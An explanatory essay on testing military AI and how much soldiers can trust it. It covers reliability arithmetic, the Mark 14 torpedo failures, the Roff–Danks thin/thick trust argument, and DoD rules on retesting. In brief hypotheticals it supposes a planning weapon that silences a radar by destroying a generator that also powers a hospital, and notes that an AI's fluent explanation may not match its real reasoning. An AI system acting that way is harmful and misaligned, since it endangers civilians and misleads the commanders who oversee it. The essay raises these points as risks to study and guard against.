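# Why military AI that learns and plans is hard to trust and to test

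## How weapons are tested, and what learning and planning change

Armed forces rely on a weapon because they have tested it. Before a navy issues a missile to its ships, engineers and crews fire some under known conditions, compare the results with the navy's requirements, and infer how the rest of the stock will behave in war. The general name for this process is testing and evaluation. Some writers call the resulting confidence "thin trust" because it rests on a record of past results rather than on an understanding of someone's reasons.

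Testers so routinely use a weapon's test record to predict its later performance that they seldom state what the prediction assumes. Those assumptions matter when a weapon uses artificial intelligence (AI) that learns or plans, because a system that learns can change after its tests, and a system that plans can act in ways that no tester scheduled. An ordinary anti-ship missile, by contrast, neither learns nor plans. Its radar seeker searches for an echo of a certain strength and shape, its computer runs a fixed program, and the missile flies to the echo and explodes. That program stays the same even after the missile has spent years at sea.

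### From the test range to the fleet

American practice splits the testing of such a missile into two phases, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the Department of the Air Force (DAF). In the first, developmental testing, engineers check components, then subsystems, then the whole weapon against the technical specification. They would measure how long the missile's motor burns, at what range the seeker locks on, and whether the guidance software can handle a lost signal. In the second, operational testing, typical military users rather than the manufacturer's specialists handle the weapon in conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange, and evaluators judge whether it accomplishes the mission. For the missile, that means an ordinary crew, bad weather, and a target that turns and jams.

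A missile that fails a developmental test goes back to its designers. One that fails an operational test returns to developmental testing, and only a missile that passes both reaches the fleet. The service declares an initial operating capability once an ordinary unit can use the weapon effectively. It declares a full capability, sometimes years later, when the weapon has shown it can perform all its missions, and testing and development then end.

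Engineers use two similar words for different checks. To verify a missile is to check that it does what its specification says. To validate it is to check that the specified missile serves its real purpose in its real setting. A missile may hit every target in its specification, all of them large ships in a calm sea, and be useless to a navy whose enemy uses small fast boats. That missile passes verification and fails validation. (Arms controllers also speak of verification, but they mean checking whether states keep a treaty.)

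The test article is the particular item, or version of the software, that the testers tried. A live test destroys a missile, so a navy goes to war with other missiles like the one it tested. The test result applies to those missiles only to the extent that they resemble the test article.

Testers also use simulation, because missiles are expensive and enemy ships are not available as targets. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for American testers, permits simulated results in place of live ones where no real threat is available, or where scale, safety or the limits of the test range rule out a live trial. The testers must first accredit the simulation for its intended use. They check it against live data, quantify the remaining uncertainty, and accredit it only for the part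 of the weapon's operating range where they have checked it. Under these rules, simulation can greatly extend what testers learn from a set of live trials, but they still need to fire some missiles to get the live data.

### What a run of successes assumes

Suppose the navy fires thirty missiles and all thirty hit. It can expect the thousand in its magazines to do the same if four conditions hold.

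1. The article stays as tested. The missiles in the magazine have the same hardware and software as the thirty, and will still have them on the day of use.
2. The trials are independent draws from one stable process. One hit does not make the next more likely, and no hidden common cause ties the results together.
3. Testers can list the conditions of use and sample them: ranges, sea states, types of target, kinds of jamming.
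4. Testers define the correct outcome in advance. Everyone agrees before the shot what counts as a hit, and can observe whether one occurred.

Real missiles meet these conditions only roughly. Ten test firings by one crew in one afternoon may not show how the missile performs with other crews or on other days. Propellant also ages, factories change suppliers, and enemies buy new jammers. But most such changes come from an event that somebody can notice, such as a new part or a new theatre of war, and an engineer who notices it can order another test.

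Where the conditions hold, the arithmetic is short. Engineers speak of success testing when they plan a series in which they expect no failures, and Schenkelberg (2015) traces the method to the binomial distribution, the mathematics of repeated trials with two possible outcomes. Let R be the missile's reliability, the probability that a single shot succeeds. If the shots are independent, the probability that n of them all succeed is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. A missile with reliability R or worse could therefore produce an unbroken run of n hits only by a piece of luck whose probability is at most Rⁿ. Testers who want 95 percent confidence demand a run so long that this luck has a chance of 5 percent or less:

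Rⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln R.

For R = 0.95, fifty-eight successes fall just short (0.95⁵⁸ is about 0.051) and fifty-nine suffice (0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.048).

| Reliability the testers want to claim | Successes in a row they need, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

The documentation for reliability, a software library for such calculations, gives the same figure of 2,995 for the last row. The number of trials is approximately n ≈ 3 / (1 − R), so each tenfold cut in the failure rate requires about ten times as many trials. The 95 percent describes the test procedure, not the missile. Testers who always follow this rule will pass a weapon of reliability R or worse at most one time in twenty.

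A single failure breaks the run, but testers can plan for failures. A guide from the standards body ASTM covers test plans that set the sample size, test time and maximum number of failures from the required reliability and confidence. Allowing one failure raises the number of shots needed for the 95 percent claim from 59 to 93.

The navy's thirty hits thus support a claim of about 90 percent. Ten hits would support 74 percent. Most budgets can't cover the tests needed to support a much higher figure. According to the National Academies, the 412th Test Wing, which tests aircraft and their weapons at Edwards Air Force Base in California, flies over 1,900 test missions a year across all its programmes. Supporting a 99.9 percent claim for one missile would take more than a year and a half of those missions, with a shot on every mission and no misses.

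### Where testing runs out

A 90 percent success rate may be acceptable for hitting a target, but it is too low for safety requirements, such as preventing a missile from turning back on the ship that fired it. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli, engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center, worked through the arithmetic of much higher reliability for software on which lives depend, such as the programs that control aircraft. Engineers have traditionally required such systems to have a probability of failure between one in ten million and one in a billion for a mission of one to ten hours.

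Software fails because of faults present from the first day, not because it wears out. A fault causes a failure when a particular input arrives, so any randomness comes from the inputs. Butler and Finelli assume that each input has the same small chance p of causing a failure, and that K inputs arrive every hour. The probability of at least one failure in t hours is then 1 − (1 − p)ᴷᵗ, or very nearly 1 − e⁻ᴷᵖᵗ. For that probability to be one in a billion over a ten-hour mission, the average time to a failure must be about ten billion hours. Testers running one copy of the program would wait an average of 1.14 million years for it to fail once. With 10,000 copies running side by side, they would wait 114 years, and a single failure would still give them a very uncertain estimate of the failure rate.

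Engineers had hoped to get round this in two ways. One was to remove faults as they appear, plot the falling failure rate and extrapolate. Butler and Finelli tried this on published data from six programs. For one of them, the fitted curve implied that programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that finding the last would take some 340,000 years. The other was redundancy, in which three separate teams write the program and the system takes the majority answer. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the versions fail independently, a system that runs once a second has about a one in a hundred million chance of failing in any hour. That figure depends on independence, and when the computer scientists Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were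 independent. Testing can't confirm independence either. Butler and Finelli describe a case in which testers could run a system for a hundred years, probably see no joint failure, and still overestimate its reliability several hundredfold.

Some of this software may be as good as its makers hope, but nobody can show this by running it. Butler and Finelli thought the honest options were to relax the requirement to a level that tests can reach or to stop claiming that tests demonstrate it, and they liked neither. They allow an exception for programs that receive an input once a day or once a month and that testers can run much faster than real time, but a missile's guidance computer is not such a program. Their calculation also assumes that the failure probability, p, is constant. If it changes over time, they note, testers must estimate it separately for each point in time, which adds work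 to a task that is already impossible.

### The Mark 14 torpedo

Much more modest claims can also fail when test conditions differ from those in war. The US Navy entered the Second World War with a submarine torpedo, the Mark 14, that had passed its tests but did not work. The Bureau of Ordnance, the navy's weapons office, developed it at the Naval Torpedo Station in Newport, Rhode Island. According to *Torpedoes*, a chapter in the Bureau's official history, the weapon went through "extensive proving" on the Newport range. It still had three serious defects, each of which concealed the next.

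The torpedo ran about ten feet too deep. Each one cost around $10,000, and Newport wanted its practice shots back, so it replaced the warhead with an exercise head full of liquid, which the torpedo expelled at the end of its run so that it would float. Over the years the Bureau enlarged the explosive charge from 507 to 668 pounds, and the exercise head no longer weighed the same as the warhead. The depth gear, which worked by water pressure, had a subtler fault. The Naval Submarine League's technical history explains that water flowing over the tail of a fast torpedo presses less than still water at the same depth. The gear therefore registered too shallow a depth and steered the torpedo down. The recorder Newport used to check the depth sat in the exercise head, at a spot where the pressure was too low by almost the same amount, so its readings matched the gear's and both were wrong. Because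 every shot repeated the same error, a thousand shots held no more information about the true depth than one. Newport did sometimes fire through nets, which gave an independent measurement, but its engineers discounted the net results when they contradicted the recorder.

Once crews had corrected the depth, the magnetic exploder began to malfunction. This secret device was meant to set off the warhead under a ship's keel when it detected the steel hull's disturbance of the earth's magnetic field. The disturbance depends on the angle of the field, which is steep at Newport and flat near the magnetic equator, and Newport did most of its testing at one magnetic latitude. There were almost no live trials. *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study* (Matthews, 2011), which relies partly on a television documentary, reports two before production, one of which failed. The Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective*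 also reports two shots, at the hulk of an old submarine, with one success, but in the official history the first shot sank the hulk. The difference hardly matters statistically, because one success in one shot supports, at 95 percent confidence, a claim of only 5 percent reliability, and one success in two supports about 2.5 percent.

Other pre-war trials had a different flaw. *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* (Cox, 2017) reports that Newport replaced the magnetic sensor with an upward-looking camera and counted a run beneath the target as a success, so a torpedo could pass without exploding. In combat, many torpedoes blew up before they reached the ship. Submariners estimated the share at 10 percent, while the Bureau estimated it at 2 percent.

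In mid-1943 Admiral Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, had the magnetic feature switched off. (Most accounts date his order to 24 June, the official history to 24 July.) That left the contact exploder, which was meant to fire when the torpedo struck a hull but often failed on a square hit. The same mechanism had passed its tests and worked well in an earlier torpedo that ran at 33.5 knots. The newer torpedo ran at 46 knots, which almost doubled the force of a head-on impact, enough to bend the pins that guided the firing mechanism. When submariners at Pearl Harbor dropped ten dummy warheads 90 feet onto a steel plate, seven exploders failed, according to another Naval Submarine League article.

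Validation failed as well. The navy had wanted a magnetic exploder to break the keels of battleships, whose sides were protected against torpedoes. But by the 1930s the battle fleet was becoming too fast for submarines to accompany, and the submarines' main targets would be merchant ships, which had no such protection. Matthews argues that the navy no longer needed such a risky device but never revised the requirement.

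Combat experience was slow to expose the defects, because a captain at a periscope, often at night, could easily mistake a premature explosion for a hit. In mid-1943 the submarine command at Pearl Harbor reported only nine failures of the contact exploder in more than 1,800 shots. The figure was badly wrong, and it reinforced the Bureau's confidence. A cheap experiment settled the depth question. In June 1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded the submarines in Western Australia, had torpedoes fired into a fishing net and measured the depth of the holes. By then, Cox notes, the fleet had fired over 800 in combat. The Bureau conceded the ten-foot error on 1 August, and took until the autumn of 1943 to fix all three defects. Its chief then ruled that the navy would adopt no torpedo device without tests "under conditions simulating as nearly as possible those which will be encountered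 in battle", which is close to the modern definition of an operational test.

After that, the Mark 14 was a good weapon, and the navy kept it until 1980. The repairs lasted because a torpedo does not change from one shot to the next. If it ran ten feet too deep in June, it still did in August, so crews could set it ten feet shallower until the engineers found the cause.

### Learning and planning

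Learning is a change in a system's behaviour that comes from data or experience, without a programmer writing the new behaviour. Learning before fielding means that developers train the system on data or in simulation, then freeze it and issue it. Learning in service means that its behaviour changes after issue, through retraining, updates or a memory that the system keeps. Planning is choosing a sequence of actions to reach a goal when nobody wrote the sequence in advance. A system can have either ability without the other.

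An image classifier, a program that names the objects in a picture, has learned from data but does not plan. Its developers train it on thousands of labelled photographs, fix the resulting numbers inside it, and deploy it to tell tanks from trucks in drone footage. It gives each picture one label, and because its numbers are fixed, the same picture will get the same label next year. This makes it as stable to test as a missile. Its weakness is the range of things it may see. The National Academies consider it certain that AI models in service will meet conditions absent from their training data and behave in ways nobody anticipated. Their simplest example is a classifier that mislabels an object it has never seen, an error that matters much more when a targeting decision depends on the label. Ordinary programs also meet unexpected conditions, but engineers can read their rules and guess where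 they will fail, which is harder with a classifier because nobody wrote its rule.

Older route planners follow a fixed procedure that a programmer wrote by hand. Given a map, the positions of enemy radars and the fuel on board, such a planner compares possible paths and returns the safe one that uses the least fuel. It plans, because no human wrote the route, but it does not learn, so the same inputs always produce the same route. Testers cannot try every map, but they can read the procedure and check any route against a short set of rules, such as staying out of radar range and arriving with fuel to spare.

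An AI agent, meaning an AI model connected to tools and memory that pursues a goal over many steps, can both learn and plan. Told to find an enemy's supply route, it might search a database, request a drone flight, study the pictures, and store a note that a certain bridge is down. The next day it plans differently because of the note. It is then no longer quite the system that the testers examined, even though no developer has changed it.

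Even without such a memory, learning in service is close to routine for military AI. The National Academies point out that developers have to retrain models as conditions change, then evaluate the new version under both the old and the new conditions. Units far forward may lack the data links to send their recordings home, so some retraining may have to happen in the field. Two copies of a system that were identical when they left the factory could then differ within weeks, and testing one would no longer show how the other behaves. The committee judges that the existing Air Force process, which draws a clear line between developmental and operational tests, served most weapons well for 70 years but was not designed for AI and does not work for it.

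If a weapon keeps learning in service, it may stop matching the version that was tested, and its trials may no longer all come from one stable process. Learning before fielding mostly makes the conditions of use harder to list. Planning also makes them harder to list, because the system's own choices help determine which situations it meets. It also makes a correct outcome harder to define in advance, because a goal may have many acceptable routes to it and some terrible ones that nobody thought to forbid.

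## The view that such systems need a different kind of trust

In *Trust but Verify* (2018), Heather Roff, who writes on the ethics of military AI, and David Danks, a philosopher and psychologist, argue that better tests of weapons that learn and plan will not be enough. They say that a soldier who fights beside an autonomous weapon needs a kind of trust that a test record cannot provide, and that armed forces cannot create it with their current ways of buying weapons and training people.

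People who hold this view mean thick trust, which rests on understanding why another acts. Danks's trust in his computer is an example of thin trust. In *Finding trust and understanding in autonomous technologies*, Danks (2016) says he trusts it because he knows how it will function, including when it will break down, and that he doesn't need to know why. In a passage reprinted by the blog Ethical Psychology (2017), he explains that his trust in his wife rests instead on knowing her beliefs, values and personality. He still trusts her when she surprises him, but a computer that surprised him as often would be a bad computer.

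Thick trust matters in war because it carries over to new conditions. A sergeant who knows that a corporal will not leave a wounded man behind can predict what the corporal will do in a town neither of them has seen, without first running a trial there.

### The argument step by step

The slides of a talk by Roff and Danks, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, set out the reasoning most plainly. In paraphrase:

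1. Soldiers need only thin trust in their equipment.
2. Soldiers need thick trust in one another.
3. An autonomous weapon can do new things even in familiar conditions, so soldiers can't have thin trust in it.
4. It has no human beliefs, desires or reasons, so soldiers are unlikely to know why it acts, and can't have thick trust in it either.
5. Under present training, doctrine and practice, soldiers therefore have no good basis for trusting it.

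The first premise holds because a rifle's behaviour has purely mechanical causes. The soldier needs to know that the rifle fires and how often it jams, and can leave the rest to the armourer. The Mark 14 torpedo fits too, since submariners needed only a correct record of how deep it ran. The second premise holds because conditions in battle change quickly and no training programme can include them all. Soldiers have to rely on comrades in situations for which they have no record, and they can do so because people do act for reasons.

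The third premise depends on which machines it covers. Roff and Danks mean weapons that find, choose and attack targets without an operator intervening, respond to changes in their surroundings, and plan beyond the immediate goal. They placed such weapons in the near future. In *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, an interview in the technology magazine Increment, Danks gives the example of a robot ordered to clear a room of hostile forces. He would not know in advance how it would move through the room or what it would count as hostile.

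The third premise is weak for a robot's choice of path but strong for its judgements about what is hostile. A weapon can be unpredictable in detail and still predictable in the ways that matter. A commander doesn't care which way a robot goes round a table, and a hand-written route planner often produces a route that nobody expected, yet every route stays out of radar range. But the robot in Danks's example also has to judge what is hostile. That judgement decides who dies, and nobody has a short rule to check it against.

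The fourth premise concerns how people explain one another's behavior, which they do in terms of beliefs, desires and reasons. Roff and Danks doubt that such explanations fit an autonomous weapon, particularly one that learns. They describe these weapons as neither mere tools nor moral agents, so neither form of trust fits them well.

They conclude from this that more autonomy means less trust, at least for weapons of the near future, and they call this conclusion paradoxical. An armed force gives a weapon more freedom so that its soldiers can hand over more of the work, but the more freedom the weapon has, the less they know about what it will do. The claim has to be about how much trust soldiers are justified in having, not how much they feel. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, notes in an essay that people already tend to over-trust highly complex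 systems, while an article from the Modern War Institute reports that American service members can be sceptical of AI partners.

### Planning autonomy and learning autonomy

Roff and Danks insist that planning autonomy is not the same as learning autonomy. The distinction helps to show where their argument is strong.

Suppose a commander orders a weapon that plans its own actions to silence an enemy radar. It might strike the radar, wait for the crew to switch it off, or destroy the generator that powers it. Any of these plans would silence the radar, but the generator may also power a hospital. If the weapon's software doesn't change, the commander is surprised only because nobody worked through this case beforehand.

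A weapon that learns poses a further difficulty because its behaviour can change between uses. It might strike the radar directly in March but attack the generator instead in June. Whatever its operators had understood about its reasons would then be as out of date as its test record.

Planning therefore mainly threatens thin trust, while learning threatens both thin and thick trust. The fourth premise looks doubtful for a weapon that plans without learning, because a soldier can know why a hand-written route planner chose its route more exactly than anyone can know why a human soldier chose his. Roff and Danks seem to see the difference, since they remark that human concepts may fail "particularly" for learning weapons. Their argument is strongest against a weapon that has learned its goals or judgements from data, especially if it keeps learning in service.

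AI agents that describe their plans in plain English complicate the fourth premise, because a soldier can now ask one for its reasons. But the answer helps only if it matches the process that produced the action, and a fluent answer doesn't prove that it does.

### Three routes to trust

Roff and Danks propose three ways soldiers might come to trust such a weapon, and suspect that armed forces may need all three.

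One proposal is to have a specialist handler, like the soldier who works with a military dog. The handler reads the dog's behavior so the rest of the squad doesn't have to. Wood (2026) develops this comparison into a fuller proposal in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*. He wants armed forces to stop calling people "users" of autonomous systems and treat them as handlers, partly because a handler is clearly responsible for what the animal does. He acknowledges that the comparison doesn't hold in every respect and offers it as a starting point.

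A handler who spent months with one weapon would learn its habits, the conditions in which it does badly, and perhaps the signs that it is about to make a mistake, which is much more than a test report contains. But the handler would learn mostly what the weapon does, not why. Dog handlers can more easily understand why a dog does something, since dogs get tired, hungry and frightened much as people do. A dog also changes little within a few days, whereas a software update can change a weapon's behaviour overnight. Unlike dogs, however, weapons can have identical copies, so anything a handler learns about one whose software is frozen applies to every identical copy.

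Another route is to train the weapon with the whole unit, in boot camp or on low-stakes missions. DARPA, the American military research agency, tried something similar in Squad X, a programme that paired infantry squads with ground and air robots. According to CSET, one lesson from its experiments in early 2019 was to include the AI when a squad plans and rehearses a mission, so that soldiers have to work out how far to trust it. Such training would show the unit how the weapon interprets ordinary orders. For example, a squad might discover in an exercise, before operating among civilians, that the weapon treats a man with a shovel as armed.

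Rare errors would probably stay hidden. As with missile shots, a unit would need 59 exercises in a row without a bad surprise to support a claim of 95 percent reliability. Soldiers also move between units. *Trusted Partners*, a longer CSET study by Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021), says that one of the hardest problems in the field is making trust that a system has earned in a fixed setting carry over to changing settings, other machines and new human team members.

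The last route is to change how armed forces develop and buy these weapons, so that everyone concerned understands the weapons and their uses. Users would learn which data the developers trained the weapon on, what goal they gave it, and where they expect it to fail. Lyons, Clark and colleagues make a related proposal in *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems*. They want designers, testers and users to share an account of a system's goals, intent and limits, and to practise with the system in realistic scenarios, as part of verifying and validating it.

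Of the three, this comes closest to supplying a "why". Its weakness is that developers can report only what they meant the weapon to learn, so even an honest and complete file may describe their intention better than it describes the machine. Information also doesn't help a force that isn't ready to use it. In a later interview with the Carnegie Council, Roff said that even the best autonomous machine will not work as its designers expect if the organisation is unprepared and the operators untrained. The Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon, takes a similar view. In a passage that the Naval Postgraduate School quotes, the institute says it is "simply wrong" to think that design choices and testing can build any important kind of trust into a system.

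### What armies know about people

Human soldiers also learn and plan. They change with experience and can act unexpectedly even in familiar conditions. Armies don't test one recruit repeatedly to predict how the others will behave. If novel behaviour ruled out trust, armies couldn't trust their own troops. Roff and Danks can answer that troops have thick trust in one another, but that answer depends on armies knowing things about people that they don't know about machines.

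The most important basis for trust between soldiers is a shared psychology. An officer who has never met a private can still assume that the private wants to live, fears shame, recognises a child and would be horrified to shoot a friend. These assumptions hold even in places where the army has never fought. No one can assume as much about a trained machine. It may classify ten thousand vehicles correctly and then fail on one lying on its side, an error that no human sentry would make and that few officers would think to guard against.

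Training alone adds less than it seems to. Roff and Danks themselves say that a few months of basic training could hardly cover the situations of a war. Basic training works because recruits arrive with about eighteen years of experience in a human society, and because instructors can guess how a lesson learned on the range will generalise. Simulation may give a machine far more practice than any recruit gets, without giving its instructors the same ability to guess how its lessons will generalise.

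Punishment deters soldiers because they foresee it and care about it. The threat of a court martial gives a private a reason to obey the law when no officer is watching, and it gives the officer a reason to expect obedience. A weapon has no career or liberty to lose, so the threat of punishment can't influence it unless its developers have built in something that plays the same role. Danks told Increment that in Western militaries the person who deploys an autonomous weapon would still answer for its failures, so commanders have good reason to avoid one that they do not really trust. This accountability makes commanders careful, but it doesn't help them predict what the weapon will do.

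Heller (2023) counters that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and masters every emotion. Decades of psychological research show that bias, fear and bodily limits distort people's decisions, above all in combat. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, gives an example in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), an article for the magazine Technology and Society. In April 1994, two American fighters patrolling northern Iraq shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people aboard. The pilots had mistaken them for Iraqi Hind helicopters. A controller on a nearby radar aircraft had cleared the Black Hawks to enter the area, but a colleague on the same aircraft, who was talking to the fighters, did not know this. One investigation counted 130 human errors behind the accident.

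The pilots and controllers belonged to one air force and had every reason for thick trust in one another, but this didn't save the helicopters. Roff and Danks can accept this, because they need only say that thick trust among soldiers is necessary, not that it is sufficient. They could add that human errors of this kind are familiar, so air forces can design procedures to guard against them, though imperfectly. Scale also matters, because a fault in a weapon's software is present in every copy. A thousand copies that meet the same unusual scene may all make the same mistake, while one pilot's misjudgement is usually limited to that pilot.

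### Certification or control in place of trust

Cummings would judge autonomous weapons by whether they perform better than soldiers do, rather than by what soldiers understand about them. She proposes that people certify these weapons at two levels. At the strategic level, a senior decision maker certifies that a target is legitimate and under what conditions it remains so. At the design level, the makers and the military buyers must prove that the weapon identifies and engages targets significantly better than humans would in similar circumstances, and that it respects the rules of engagement when something unexpected happens. She would also end the legal protection that American manufacturers have when their weapons cause accidents on the battlefield.

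In her view, the Tomahawk cruise missile already passes. It finds its way by comparing the scene below with stored digital maps, uses no machine learning, and hits fixed, well-mapped targets more accurately than a pilot can. Its remaining mistakes come from people who choose the wrong target or enter the wrong coordinates. People made that kind of mistake in 1999, when an American aircraft dropped a satellite-guided bomb on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade instead of a supply warehouse about 500 yards away. The coordinates were based on faulty maps and had been poorly reviewed.

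A commander could rely on a certificate of this kind without thick trust, because a weapon that makes fewer fatal errors than people do across the situations it will meet is worth using even if nobody knows why it acts. However, nobody can yet issue such a certificate for the weapons that Roff and Danks have in mind. Cummings says that engineers do not know how to test these systems for errors, or how to predict when a vision system will misidentify an object, and she would keep people in charge of finding moving targets until they do. The standard of "similar circumstances" also works only if somebody can list the circumstances. Cummings thus agrees with Roff and Danks that thin trust is missing today, but they differ over whether engineers could one day restore it. Even a weapon that does better than human pilots on average over a thousand engagements may do worse than they would in a particular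 one, and knowing the reasons for its errors would help a commander judge when that is likely.

McFarland, in *Reconciling trust and control in the military use of artificial intelligence*, questions whether trust should be the central idea. Developers talk about making AI trustworthy, and so concede that its users will remain uncertain about what it will do. Diplomats and lawyers talk about control, meaning that responsible people can keep a weapon's behaviour within set bounds, and they almost never discuss relying on trust. McFarland finds existing law "virtually silent" on how people must relate to the weapons they operate. He also reports that researchers who study organisations disagree about whether control is a substitute for trust or the two reinforce each other.

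He suggests that the law should set outer limits and leave open how a system works within them, and that designers should ensure operators never have to trust the system beyond those limits. If the limits are one square of desert, two hours and no targets except radars, the commander only has to trust the system to stay within them. Thin trust may be enough for some of these limits, since engineers can test whether a weapon stays inside a square much more easily than whether it judges well.

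Roff and Danks have a fair reply, which is that someone must still trust the weapon to keep within its limits, and that "attack only radars" is itself a judgement of the kind that caused the difficulty. The diplomats' own idea of control also involves trust. In April 2021 the chair of the United Nations group on autonomous weapons summarised what control might involve, in a list quoted by McFarland that includes how predictable a weapon should be and how well its operators should understand it. Those requirements closely resemble thin and thick trust. *Meaningful human command* (2023), which treats trust as an explicit contract whose terms the weapon must keep, has the same problem. It concedes that a contract may not fully explain behaviour that emerges only in use, and leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough.

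Another response is to deny that thick trust makes sense for machines at all. *Trust in AI*, from the London defence institute RUSI, says that people trust an AI when they hold certain expectations of its behaviour, with no reference to intention or morality. Some experiments support this. Konaev and colleagues cite one in which a robot worked with a human partner on reconnaissance missions, and its explanations had no significant effect on trust as long as it was able and reliable. But this is evidence of how people feel in missions designed by researchers, and thick trust is supposed to be useful outside such missions. RUSI also holds that reliability and clear explanations cannot produce trust without changes in organisation, command and training, so it comes close to two of the three routes without accepting the argument for them.

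### The argument since 2018

Konaev and colleagues at CSET address the point about learning most directly. They note that the American military is funding research on systems that keep adapting after they enter service, because a machine that cannot adapt will never be a good teammate. But they also cite Roff and Danks, who worry that this ability could undermine the human team's trust. People build trust through repeated dealings that show them what the other party values, and a system that learns may change between dealings in ways they do not expect or understand. Roff and Danks, quoted in the study, call the battlefield "a dangerous place to be figuring out the preferences and values" of such a weapon.

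Complex plans received less attention. The CSET study mostly treats a machine's plans as something a good display can show its operator. It describes a simulated robotic mule whose human partners understood it best when it displayed its intent, its logic and the likely outcome. Such a display helps with a plan to return to base, but it would help less if the plan were long and changed every few seconds, or if the operator had no time to read it.

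Others disagree about how much follows from unpredictability. The political philosopher Leveringhaus finds that some of the usual moral arguments don't distinguish autonomous weapons from older ones, but still concludes that their lack of predictability makes them problematic for now. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* accepts that unreliable or unpredictable weapons endanger civilians, but argues that this only limits how, when and where a force may use them and doesn't support a general verdict. The second position fits the premises better, because if soldiers lack thin trust in a weapon only in certain conditions, it makes sense to avoid using it in those conditions, provided that somebody can identify them.

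Wood shares the idea of the handler but puts Roff and Danks among the writers who treat trust too simply. He prefers a scheme from the psychologists Malle and Ullman, who found that ordinary people mean several things by the word. Performance trust covers whether something is capable and reliable, and moral trust covers whether it is sincere and ethical. A targeting system that found and hit enemy vehicles every time but never checked for civilians nearby would deserve full performance trust and no moral trust. A second system that often held fire to spare civilians would look less reliable but might be the better weapon. A soldier could understand the first system perfectly and refuse to switch it on for that reason, so knowing why a system acts does not make it fit to use.

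## The view that existing testing can be extended

Many professional testers doubt that weapons which learn and plan require a new kind of trust. Testers have always tried a complex weapon in only a small sample of the conditions it might meet and inferred how it would perform in the rest. Those who hold this view think AI makes that problem worse but doesn't create a new one, so they want better tests, narrower claims about what a weapon will do, and closer monitoring in service.

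*Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024) summarises a conference session in Seoul at which David Helmer, of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, argued that the goals of testing are "not fundamentally changed" for AI. In his view, older systems already pose many of the same problems. AI may aggravate them, and some methods will have to evolve, but testers still have to find the risks and reduce them.

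This view is plausible because testers already handle systems with too many settings to try them all. A device with ten two-position switches has 1,024 settings, and a fighter aircraft has far more, even without counting speeds, weather and weapon loads. Testers group conditions that should produce the same behaviour, try one or two from each group, and choose combinations carefully. For the ten switches, six well-chosen runs cover every combination of positions for any two switches. If most faults come from one switch position, or from two together, those six runs will find most of them.

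Butler and Finelli's arithmetic also supports the view that existing testing can be extended. The million-year tests in their calculation were for ordinary flight software without AI, and aircraft that depend on such software now fly every day. Engineers supplemented testing with design rules, code reviews, backup systems and years of service records.

The American defence department agrees with the testers about some planning systems. Its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), written for government test teams, treats AI that follows hand-written rules as "just software", a category that would include the older route planners. But when it discusses machine learning, the department says traditional comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible" for many AI components.

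That is a serious concession, because sampling depends on behaviour changing smoothly between the conditions tested. An aircraft that flies well at 400 knots and at 420 will almost certainly fly well at 410. Where behaviour does change sharply, as it does near the speed of sound, testers can use physics to anticipate it. A learned model, however, can produce very different outputs from nearly identical inputs. Its failures may be scattered through the middle of its normal range, and testers usually have no theory for predicting where. Helmer may be right that the goals of testing stay the same, but testers have lost one of their main reasons for thinking that a sample represents the rest of a system's behaviour.

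The National Academies committee takes a middle position. It rejects the Air Force's existing process for AI, but it also calls for re-evaluating retrained models, which means more testing rather than a substitute for testing.

Helmer's main complaint is that testers measure the algorithm and leave out the person who uses it. An algorithm that is right 95 percent of the time may do worse in practice than one that is right 90 percent of the time. If operators catch only a fifth of the more accurate algorithm's errors, 4 percent of its decisions still go wrong. If they catch four fifths of the less accurate one's errors, only 2 percent of its decisions go wrong. Many programmes assume that a human will correct the machine, but few test that assumption. Testing it is hard because AI often needs an enormous number of trials, while a test with people may have only tens of participants.

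### What American rules require

Three Pentagon documents put much of this view into practice. The most authoritative is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers weapons that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only the targets an operator has selected. The department requires these weapons to work as expected against enemies who adapt. They must also finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended. If they can't, they must break off the attack or ask the operator.

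Unless an autonomous weapon is exempt, three senior officials must approve it before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. For instance, operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or ships against incoming attack are exempt if they target equipment rather than people. The deputy secretary can waive this review when the military need is urgent, though the waiver clause does not mention the directive's separate rules on testing.

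Those rules are fairly specific about retesting. After the initial operational test, the department's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can have the service collect data on the weapon. Testers must then check that later changes have not degraded any critical safety feature. They also look for new "operating states", such as searching or tracking. The director can order extra tests of each new or revised state. A change in how the weapon moves between states may require a new operational test of the whole system. The weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it.

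These rules suit a weapon that changes only when someone modifies it. A weapon that learns while in use could keep the same operating states and the same transitions between them, while its judgement of what to engage shifted within one of those states. The directive partly allows for this by requiring the service to monitor for changes in the design or surroundings that call for more tests. But it gives no figure for how large a shift counts as a change, so someone still has to decide.

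Manual 5000.101, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), gives testers more detailed procedures. It separates data into four sets. Developers train the model on one, tune it with another, and share a third with the testers so that both sides measure the model the same way. Only the testers have the fourth, which shares no examples with the others and includes unfamiliar ones, so that a model can't pass by memorising the answers. Test plans must also state when and how often developers retrain the model. Testers must detect shifts in the incoming data promptly and support ways of returning to an earlier version or a safer mode.

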